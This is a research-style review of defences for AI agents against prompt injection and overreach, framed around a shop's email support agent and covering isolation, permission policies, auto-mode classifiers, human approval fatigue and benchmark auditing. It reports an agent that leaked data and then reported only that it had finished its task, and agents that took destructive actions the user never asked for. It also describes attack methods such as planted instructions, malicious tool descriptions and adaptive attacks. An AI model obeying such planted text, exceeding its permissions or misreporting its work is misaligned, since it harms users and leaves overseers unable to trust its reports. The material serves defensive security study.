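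The same study compares MetaPermit with a filter that reads the same information and answers only "permit" or "deny". On a matched sample with Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit completed 29.3% of tasks and the filter 12.8%, and almost no attacks succeeded against either. The fixed rules in MetaPermit may not explain the whole difference, because its prompt also warns the model at length about planted instructions and the filter's prompt doesn't. MetaPermit's decisions also varied despite its fixed rules. When the researchers submitted 50 requests 20 times each, only 42% got the same decision every time, compared with 32% for the filter.

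### Isolation and structured messages in OpenClaw

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tests two changes that designers often make together. Cheng and Tsao, who work for the security company Trend Micro, experimented with an email assistant on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. They divided the assistant into a reader, which sees the emails but can only save a summary, and an actor, which sees the summary and can send mail. They also made the assistant write its summary in fixed fields, such as sender, subject and action items, and tested each change alone and with the other.

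The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people submitted 461,640 attempts to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. After filtering out failures and duplicates, Cheng and Tsao ran the remaining 22,899 attacks against a single undefended agent using GPT-5 mini. Only 649 (2.83%) succeeded, and the researchers used those for the rest of the experiment.

| Set-up | Successful attacks out of 649 | Rate |
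|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100%, by selection |
| Single agent with structured messages | 92 | 14.18% |
| Reader and actor | 2 | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor with structured messages | 0 | 0% |

Isolation was more effective than structured messages against these attacks. In the hardest scenario, where the attacker wanted budget figures, 28.3% of attacks succeeded against structured messages alone and none succeeded against isolation.

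The selection makes the improvement over the baseline look larger than it is. Models don't always respond the same way, so some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed if Cheng and Tsao had run them again on the undefended agent. They didn't report such a rerun. They also left out the 22,250 attacks that failed at first, some of which might have succeeded against two agents. When they convert their results to 0.40% and 0.009% of the full collection, they assume that none of those attacks would have succeeded.

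The contestants had also written their attacks for a different assistant. An attacker who knew about the reader and the actor would write an email whose summary contained the instruction he wanted. That is plausible, because injected content got into 63.7% of the summaries in the full system. A program checked the summaries for email addresses and suspicious phrases, but in the experiment it recorded matches without blocking them. The actor received the planted content and didn't act on it, so the zero result depends on both the model's behaviour and the missing tool.

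Cheng and Tsao didn't measure utility. An actor that never sent an email would have scored zero as well.

### An outside test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues repeated Progent's test on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. Their test covered eight user tasks in each of three settings, and they ran it three times.

| Setting | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, Progent | Adapted attacks, Progent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, Progent |
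|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The utility figures are for tasks under attack. In the banking setting, Progent stopped most attacks without reducing utility. In the office setting, the small model ignored the planted instructions even with no defence, so Progent halved utility without improving security. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. GPT-4o kept its utility with Progent in the developers' own test, so much of the loss probably came from using a weak model to write the policies.

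Narisetty and colleagues adapted the attack by describing the attacker's action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, hoping the policy-writing model would add a permission for it. On average the adapted attack did worse than the ordinary one, perhaps because the agent was less likely to follow the gentler wording. The low 2.6% may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to Progent. They wrote the attack by hand and used a single template. Their employer, LaunchSafe, is also building products on this kind of defence. Even so, the result agrees with the low rates that Progent's developers found with their own adaptive attacks.

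### Agents that type their own commands

Progent checks calls to tools with known arguments, but many coding agents write shell commands, lines of text that can read, change or run almost anything on a computer. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models on 40 tasks using shell commands, mostly in software work. They planted instructions they had written by hand in places such as file names, file contents and program output. Without defences, 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average.

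The researchers compared defences on tasks where attacks had worked unusually often. On these tasks, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence. Llama Guard reduced that rate only to 44.0% and Qwen Guard to 43.8%, which is not very surprising because both are filters for harmful chat. Reminding the agent at every step to follow only the user's request reduced the rate to 14.3%.

They then ported two architectural designs to the shell and ran them on 200 cases per model.

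| Model | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, CaMeL-style | Attacks, Progent port | Tasks, undefended | Tasks, CaMeL-style | Tasks, Progent port |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
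| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

Neither port measurably reduced attacks. The only clear change was an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under Progent. In the main test, a spending limit had ended some of that model's runs early, so its low attack rate without a defence may not be a fair baseline. Three of the models also lost most of their utility under the Progent port.

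Unlike the architectural ports, Meta SecAlign clearly helped against fixed attacks. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% with the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama to 11.5% with the SecAlign-trained version, and from 29.6% to 7.8% with the 70-billion-parameter model. However, Nasr and colleagues broke a version of this defence with adaptive attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own ports, which differ greatly from the originals. Their CaMeL-style version has no quarantined model and no interpreter. The agent reads the planted text before it writes its next command, which the original's privileged model does not do. A program then checks the command against a policy based on the user's request.

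The commands themselves are also hard to judge. One attack asks the agent to lower a version number in a project file, and another asks it to hide certain files from version control. The agent routinely makes edits like these, so a rule that lets it change project files also allows the attacks, while forbidding such changes would stop its work.

The way the study counted successful attacks may also have hidden some of the benefit. A judge model marked a run as compromised if the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and the matching instructions for human reviewers explicitly included unsuccessful attempts. If an agent tried to upload a private key and the control blocked the command, the run could still count as a successful attack. This favours training, which prevents the attempt, over a control that stops its effect. The study also measured actual changes to files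 and accounts, but it compared the ports only on the judge model's measure.

The researchers also took 456 attacks that had succeeded against the shell agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex, which give the model structured tools. Only 22.4% worked again. Structured tools may explain part of the drop, but as in the OpenClaw experiment, only attacks that had already succeeded were repeated, and some of them would have failed on a second try anyway.

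### When the attacker supplies the tool

*A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives information-flow control a harder test, in which the attacker writes one of the agent's tools. The paper assumes that the agent picks tools from a public collection by their names and descriptions. The attacker first optimises the tool's description until the agent often chooses it. He then uses logs of the agent's behaviour to improve the text the tool returns, so that the agent sends the tool private data, changes files or abandons its task.

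The agent running on GLM-4.6, the model used to develop the attack, called the malicious tool in 93.6% of tasks on average, and 74.4% of attacks succeeded. On four other models, the same tools had an average success rate of 24.5%. GPT-5 called the tool most of the time but never leaked data or made a forbidden change. The study concludes that runtime information-flow controls, which include FIDES, left some risk in its tests.

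Some of this risk arises because FIDES's guarantee requires trustworthy tool descriptions, and here the attacker wrote one. Labels can still stop private data from going to the attacker's tool if the developer has marked that tool as an outsider. They don't stop the attacker from wasting the agent's time, and one version of the attack raised the cost of a task to 32 times the normal level without using any private data. The shop chose its own tools, so it avoids this attack until someone connects a third party's tool, such as a courier's parcel tracker.

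### How precisely a rule can describe the work

Staff can list which orders and amounts the shop's refund function should accept. Almost any other call is wrong, so a control can block it without losing legitimate work. Much of AgentDojo is like this, and CaMeL with Qwen3-235B and Progent with GPT-4o reduced utility little or not at all on that benchmark. Shell commands have no such short list of acceptable values. In AgentDyn, the right next step may depend on a web page the agent hasn't opened yet, so a policy written at the start either blocks legitimate work or has to be expanded during the task.

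Most of the shop's email is of the first kind. Customers ask where an order is or report damage, and a few programs cover both. But a customer might also write that she is moving house, wants one parcel sent to a neighbour and would like to exchange a lamp if the green one is back in stock. A strict design would handle that email badly, but the shop can send it to staff. The shop should measure how many emails go to staff, because even a very secure design saves little work if it sends them two-thirds of the email.

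The comparisons are weaker evidence on whether the shop still needs a filter. AgentDyn and INFUSE tested defences one at a time, so they don't show what a filter adds once the architectural limits are in place. Their attacks also aimed to make the agent take some action. To catch abusive replies, the shop still needs a control that checks the text.

### Why adaptive tests haven't settled the matter

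Most of these comparisons used attacks written in advance. Filters looked strong in tests of this kind until Nasr and colleagues attacked them, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that confidence in strict designs rests on the same kind of test. Repeating Nasr and colleagues' method on strict designs wouldn't be enough, because the attacker has to reach his goal through actions that the policy permits, or corrupt a part of the system that still depends on a model. Most benchmark goals require a forbidden action, so better-worded attacks can't achieve them, and another failed attack adds little evidence that the design is secure.

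Narisetty and colleagues propose attacks that would test these designs properly:

- optimising the planted text against the particular control;
- making untrusted data appear to come from a trusted source;
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action;
- looking for side channels, such as errors that reveal a secret.

They also want to know whether an attacker can succeed using only permitted actions. At the shop, the attacker would do this by getting the agent to refund the chairs when the customer had complained about the lamp.

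In AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues ran an automated attacker against Progent, DRIFT and CaMeL. Progent and DRIFT use a second model to write policies or plans. Ma and colleagues optimised the attacks against one such model and evaluated them against another, so the reported success rates are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by targeting the actual system.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested simpler controls against longer attacks. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups to extract secrets, revising its texts over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary application code that checked each reply before delivery let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This check is also a filter, but its task was unusually well defined. The shop could write a similar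 rule for the exact text of its staff notes, but a rule for addresses would be harder to write because a customer's address may belong in a reply to her but not in a reply to anyone else.

A tester can also skip persuading the model and assume that the attacker controls it, as *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) does for one of its attackers. The MetaPermit team similarly gave its control 95 malicious tool calls directly, along with a text that revealed the rules and told the model which answers to give. The control allowed none of them, though the true rate at which it allows such calls could still be about 3%. Such tests show whether a control stops a forbidden call after an attack on the agent has succeeded.

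## Approving actions: people and automated reviewers

Under the shop's policy, staff decide on every refund above $50. This protects the shop only if staff reject the bad refunds, and studies of people who approve agents' actions give reason to doubt that they will. Most of this evidence comes from coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than a support desk would.

### What Claude Code's users approve

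In its original default mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them, and the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they probably read the plans, though they may often reject one because it's a poor way to write the program rather than because it's dangerous.

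Many users have also turned off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Such a rule is fairly safe if it allows only one harmless command, but Anthropic found that 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python program, which could delete files or send them anywhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

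*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems.

Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to help much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The gap remained after the researchers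 adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions. The developers were describing their own habits, but the results still suggest that a talk about fraud won't be enough to make the shop's staff read every request.

People's standards can also slip with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed reviewers of agent-submitted code in open-source projects. Between each reviewer's early and late reviews, the approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Better agents could explain some of the rise, but Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload best fits the whole pattern.

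### A dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's alternative to these permission prompts is auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions for the user. To compare the two, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier.

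The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 800 commands the testers missed, and the testers caught 6 the classifier missed. The other figures in the table follow from the totals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

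A second reviewer who approves prompts out of habit adds almost nothing to the classifier. If the testers had reviewed only what the classifier let through, they would have caught 6 of its 116 misses, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have approved so many requests. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the testers missed about 83% even early on. Fewer prompts would have helped them a little, but they evidently also needed better prompts.

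The study has serious limits. Anthropic sells the product that performed better. The testers weren't working in their own code, and developers whose own databases were at risk might have checked more carefully. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, so the comparison covers only harmful commands that were approved. It also compares the classifier with habitual review rather than careful review. In an earlier post, Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

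Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the tester study because users choose their mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches from auto mode to checking each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more chances to do serious damage, regardless of how actions are approved.

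Anthropic nevertheless made auto mode the default on several plans from August 14. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers so that the classifier doesn't have to check everything.

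| Tier | Actions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything that the user's own narrow rules allow | Allowed |
| 2 | Edits to files inside the project folder | Allowed, because the developer can review them in version control |
| 3 | Everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services | Checked by the classifier |

Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary programs run. Many users have written such rules, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

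The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it answers with a single token, block or allow, and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions go ahead at once. If the answer is "block", the model gets the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the software can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

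The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the reasoning that led the agent to a bad action could also lead the classifier to approve it. For example, the agent might claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier. Anthropic also removes tool results because planted instructions arrive through them. If a web page tells the agent to send a password file to a stranger, the classifier doesn't receive the page, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for the file to be sent. A separate probe checks the tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

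When Anthropic also included the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The version Anthropic chose can't check facts that appear only in a tool result. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few such facts directly, including whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

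When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach, so a false alarm normally leads to only one retry. A false alarm from a filter on the shop's incoming mail, however, might turn away a customer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The shop couldn't copy this design directly, because auto mode treats the user's messages as evidence of what the agent is allowed to do, and the shop's user may be a fraudster. A reviewer for the support desk would have to judge what the agent is allowed to do from the staff's rules and the order record, and treat the customer's email as an unverified claim.

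### Missing 17% of dangerous actions, or 81%

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for each stage on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it comes from 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

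An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced a much higher figure. The researchers wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things they might cover, and how much was at stake. A typical request asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other jobs had similar names. For each request, a fixed list set out what the agent could act on and what it had to leave alone.

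The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in isolated containers, attempted 253 actions that would have changed something. Of these, 142 affected things outside the permitted list, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, or 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or 19.8%.

Some of those 253 actions belonged to the second tier, which by design the classifier doesn't check. Among the 160 it did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The agent completed tasks safely 32.8% of the time in auto mode, only slightly more often than the 29.7% with no permission checks.

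Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests measured different work. Anthropic's 52 cases arose in ordinary use. The stress test deliberately paired permitted and forbidden targets that differed only in a detail of ownership or scope. By contrast, Anthropic chose clearly dangerous commands for the tester study, and the classifier missed only 11% of them.

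In both Anthropic's cases and the stress test, the classifier's main weakness was in determining what the user had agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In the stress test, the classifier often had to determine whether a vague request covered a particular job when the tool result didn't show whose job it was. At higher stakes, it blocked more actions but was not much better at telling safe actions from dangerous ones. When Ji and colleagues moved the task from a low-impact system to a high-impact one, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while the share of safe actions blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

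The stress test used one model and artificial systems, and another language model judged the actions, though a person agreed with it on 44 of 50. The results describe auto mode as of April 2026. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, partly in response to attacks devised by Apollo Research, and an injection test by Trajectory Labs gave good results. Neither Apollo's attacks nor the injection test measured vague requests from honest users. The shop's agent was handling such a request when it cancelled two chairs after an email about a broken lamp, so a reviewer like auto mode's might well have let the cancellation through.

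### Showing what an action would do

Even a careful reviewer, whether a person or a classifier, may not be able to tell from a command's text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that deletes old build files and builds a program again. What it deletes depends on a file in the project. The same command removes only temporary files in one project and also removes the source code in another.

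The Caper system first runs each command in a sealed copy of the working environment with no network access. It records which files the command changed, whether it read any secrets and whether it tried to contact another computer. A language model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a normal-looking command did hidden damage. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, so an approver couldn't do well by blocking everything. The table's last column gives the share of harmless twins in which the approver blocked the command.

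| What the approving model received | Tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without knowing the effects, the model could avoid most of the harm only by treating every command as suspect. Observing the effects let it distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones. In Claude Code itself, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm with auto mode, and 6.9% did when Caper replaced the built-in classifier. The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model for this comparison, so the 62.7% doesn't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use. They also tested only damage that appears as soon as the command runs, and they didn't test attackers who had adapted to Caper.

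A trial run works for files, which software can restore, but not for emails. The shop's tools are much simpler than a shell, though, so its software can show exactly what a refund would do, without a trial run, by listing the amount, the order and the card.

### Studies of people who don't write software

The people at the shop who approve refunds are unlikely to be programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a preregistered study with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, it tried to post publicly that she was travelling. Every prompt described the action in plain words, with the data, recipient or amount involved.

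| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The participant sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that came up. In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. So in both groups, a person had approved most or all of the unrequested actions that went ahead.

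Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, because Yan counted any step outside the task as overreach, and people may welcome help they didn't ask for. When asked about each action separately, 88% of participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it post about the trip. Each group also had only about 40 people, and Yan added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment. The difference between the second and third groups was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

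In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, while Anthropic's testers caught 14% of the dangerous commands. The two studies differ in too many ways to identify one cause. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands, and they answered only 18 prompts. More than a third of those prompts were for unrequested actions, which gave participants good reason to keep reading. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a long run of harmless ones. The shop can control the wording and number of prompts, and it can raise the share that deserve a refusal by not asking about routine actions.

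The timing of a check matters too. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed that when an agent's result was wrong, people typically went back through its steps from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. If the only check is at the end, an early mistake means redoing many steps, while checking every step wastes time on those that went well. The researchers built a model that places checks to keep the expected total time as low as possible. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The study measured convenience rather than safety, but it supports asking for approval after the agent has settled on a plan and before it acts.

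### When an approval is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help the shop decide when to ask. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *q* the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one, *L* the loss that this would prevent, and *c* the cost of a review. Asking is worthwhile if

p · q · L > c

Suppose 2% of refund requests are fraudulent and each review takes a minute of staff time, which costs $0.50. If staff catch 60% of the fraud, reviews save more than they cost on refunds above $0.50 / (0.02 × 0.6), or about $42, so the shop's $50 limit is about right. If staff catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the break-even point rises to about $184, and reviewing refunds between $50 and $184 costs more than it saves on average. Those catch rates come from quite different tasks, so the shop needs to measure its own.

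The formula leaves out a drawback of adding prompts. If staff pay less attention as requests pile up, each additional request lowers *q* for all the others. Requiring approval for every reply would be the worst case. At 2,000 emails a day and 30 seconds each, the reviews would take nearly 17 hours of staff time, and few people would still be reading the replies after the first hour or so.

For harm that the shop can't undo, *L* may be so large that the formula always gives asking as the better choice, but approval can still be a poor control. An employee who approves a thousand harmless replies may well approve the one that contains another customer's address. The shop's limits on lookups and recipients are a better control against that leak. Approval is most useful for decisions that need judgement rather than a rule, such as whether to believe a story about a $120 lamp.

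### The shop's approval screen

The agent should work out its whole plan for handling a complaint, then ask an employee once for approval. If the plan is to refund a lamp, take no action on the chairs and send a particular reply, the employee can notice if one of these doesn't fit the complaint. Three separate approval requests would take longer and make a mismatch harder to notice.

The approval screen should show facts from systems that neither the customer nor the model can alter. Reviewers shouldn't rely on the agent's summary, because planted text can make it false.

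| What the employee sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Refund $120 for one floor lamp, order 4711 | The exact refund call that will run after approval |
| To the card ending 4417, which paid for the order | The payment record |
| Delivered on September 3, no earlier refund on this order | The order database |
| Third claim for a broken item this year | The shop's refund history |
| "It arrived in pieces", with the photo | The customer, marked as unverified |
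| The money leaves tomorrow at 9 a.m., and staff can cancel until then | The payment schedule |

The last line follows a recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. It recommends that permission systems make it clearer whether the user can reverse an action. Staff can then focus on the steps they can't reverse.

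An approval should cover only the call shown to the reviewer. If the agent then changes the amount or the order, the monitor should request approval again, and if nobody responds, the refund should not be issued. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. The shop's software therefore shouldn't offer to skip approval for a customer whose last five refunds went through. If staff really do approve every refund of a certain kind, a manager can raise the limit in the policy file.

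The employee also needs two ways to say no. One rejects this refund but lets the agent propose another, perhaps for the damaged shade instead of the whole lamp, and the other takes the case away from the agent. Salerno and colleagues similarly distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. Without this distinction, an agent may respond to each refusal with a slightly different version of the request, and a tired reviewer may eventually approve one.

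The customer is sometimes a better person to ask than staff. If the shop ever gives the agent its cancellation tool back, it can show the customer the two chairs on a page behind her login and have her confirm the cancellation, since she knows better than any employee whether she still wants them. She can't approve her own refund, because she gets the money.

Finally, the shop can borrow the method of Anthropic's study. A manager can occasionally add a fake request to the queue, with payment disabled, such as a refund for an item the customer never ordered. If staff approve most of these, the shop learns before a fraudster does that its approval step isn't working.

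## Testing a deployment and reading the results

Fake refund requests test only the approval step. Testing the whole support desk takes more work, and it's easy to get a reassuring result for the wrong reason, because the attack success rate is zero both when a control stops the attack and when the test software never delivered it. The shop should run its tests on a copy of the live system with the same model, prompts, tools and policy, but invented customers and a payment system that moves no money.

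### The attacker and his goals

The shop starts by writing down what the attacker knows, what he can reach and how often he can try. It should assume he knows the policy, as Narisetty and colleagues do in their protocol for adaptive tests. He has a customer account, so he can send emails and attachments and fill in delivery notes. He can read the replies and check whether a refund arrives. The shop might give him 100 attempts at each goal.

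The shop then defines success for each goal as an effect that ordinary code can find in the test system afterwards.

| Attacker's goal | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Learn another customer's address | The invented customer's address appears in a message or web request that left the system |
| Get too large a refund | The payment record shows more than $50 for an order without staff approval |
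| Get a refund for the wrong item | The payment record shows the chairs when the complaint was about the lamp |
| Influence later conversations | An account note contains text that isn't on the menu |

*CodeIPI*, a public test for coding agents from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a similar method. It plants dummy secrets in a container with no outbound connections, so a successful attack can't do real damage. A simple search for a secret would miss one that the agent had encoded, so testers should also read a sample of what the agent sent.

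An agent's own account of a run is unreliable. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, ran 43 attacks against GPT-5.6 Terra with no defence in place, and one succeeded. In that run, the agent leaked the data but reported only that it had finished the user's task.

Most of Shaw's study is an audit of a benchmark for planted instructions and its harness, the software that sets up each scenario, runs the agent and scores the result. The harness counted an attack as successful if the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever the agent did with it. Many legitimate tasks needed the same tool, such as a database query, so the harness often recorded an agent as compromised when it had ignored the attack and done its job. Shaw rescored the records of 258 runs by checking the arguments of each tool call, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. The shop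 would make the same mistake if it counted every refund during a test as fraud.

Very strict scoring can hide harm. If an agent tries to obey an attacker but transfers money to the wrong account, the customer still loses the money. AgentDojo counts this as a failed attack because it requires the attacker's exact arguments, as *Render Before Reading* (2026) notes.

It helps to record how far each attack got. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) uses four outcomes: the model refuses, it passes on part of the malicious content, a control around the agent intercepts the attack, or the attack reaches its goal. Suppose the model refuses 95 of 100 attacks and the shop's monitor blocks the other five. The attack success rate is zero, as it would be if the model had obeyed all 100 and the monitor had blocked them all, but in the first case the shop has tested its monitor only five times.

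### Attacks that never reach the model

The harness in Shaw's audit inserted an attack only if a description field matched one of four fixed phrases. In 39 of the 43 attack scenarios the field didn't match, and the harness ran its default content without warning and still counted the scenario as an attack. The published results therefore mostly described one crude attack repeated dozens of times. If the default content had been harmless, the same bug would have given almost any system an attack success rate near zero.

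In this benchmark, the errors together exaggerated the danger. An earlier report gave an attack success rate of 62.8% against Llama 3.1 8B. With Shaw's corrected harness, the rate was zero, although the agent had opened the planted text in 41 of the 43 scenarios. Shaw doesn't conclude that the model is safe, because the attacks were subtle and nobody had adapted them to the model.

An agent can also pass a security test by doing very little, as CaMeL's early stops with MiniMax-M2.7 showed. The small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed all ten of Shaw's trivial tool tasks because it wrote ordinary text instead of tool calls. Shaw sensibly classes its security as unmeasurable rather than calling it secure. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default prompt, but the records showed that it often put off financial actions when the request lacked details.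 The researchers then told it that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask questions. The shop could do the same to find out whether its agent is resisting attacks or just hesitating, but it should also test the prompt it uses in deployment.

Before the shop credits its defences with anything, it should therefore do the following:

- Check in the log of each run that the planted text reached the model. For its browser tests, Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always views the attack.
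- Ask the agent directly, as a trusted user, to do what the attacker wants. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* notes that AgentDojo includes such a check. If the agent can't do it on request, the failure of a planted instruction is no evidence of security.
- Run the attacks with the defences off. If they all fail, they can't be used to measure what the defences add.

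Narisetty and colleagues found that no attack succeeded on AgentDojo's office tasks, even without Progent. They suspected a fault, so they read through a run and found that the agent had read the planted text in a calendar entry and ignored it. The agent could carry out three of the six attack goals when asked directly. The zero success rate was therefore genuine, but they could not use it to measure Progent's effect, so they based their comparison on the banking and Slack tasks.

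Shaw's audit also suggests a check on the count of false rejections. The benchmark's harness counted every failed legitimate task as a false rejection by the defence, even when the task failed because the test environment lacked a file it needed. It therefore reported many false rejections in runs with no defence, where none were possible. The shop should also run its ordinary tasks with the defences off and correct any failures caused by the test itself.

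### Ordinary work, fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

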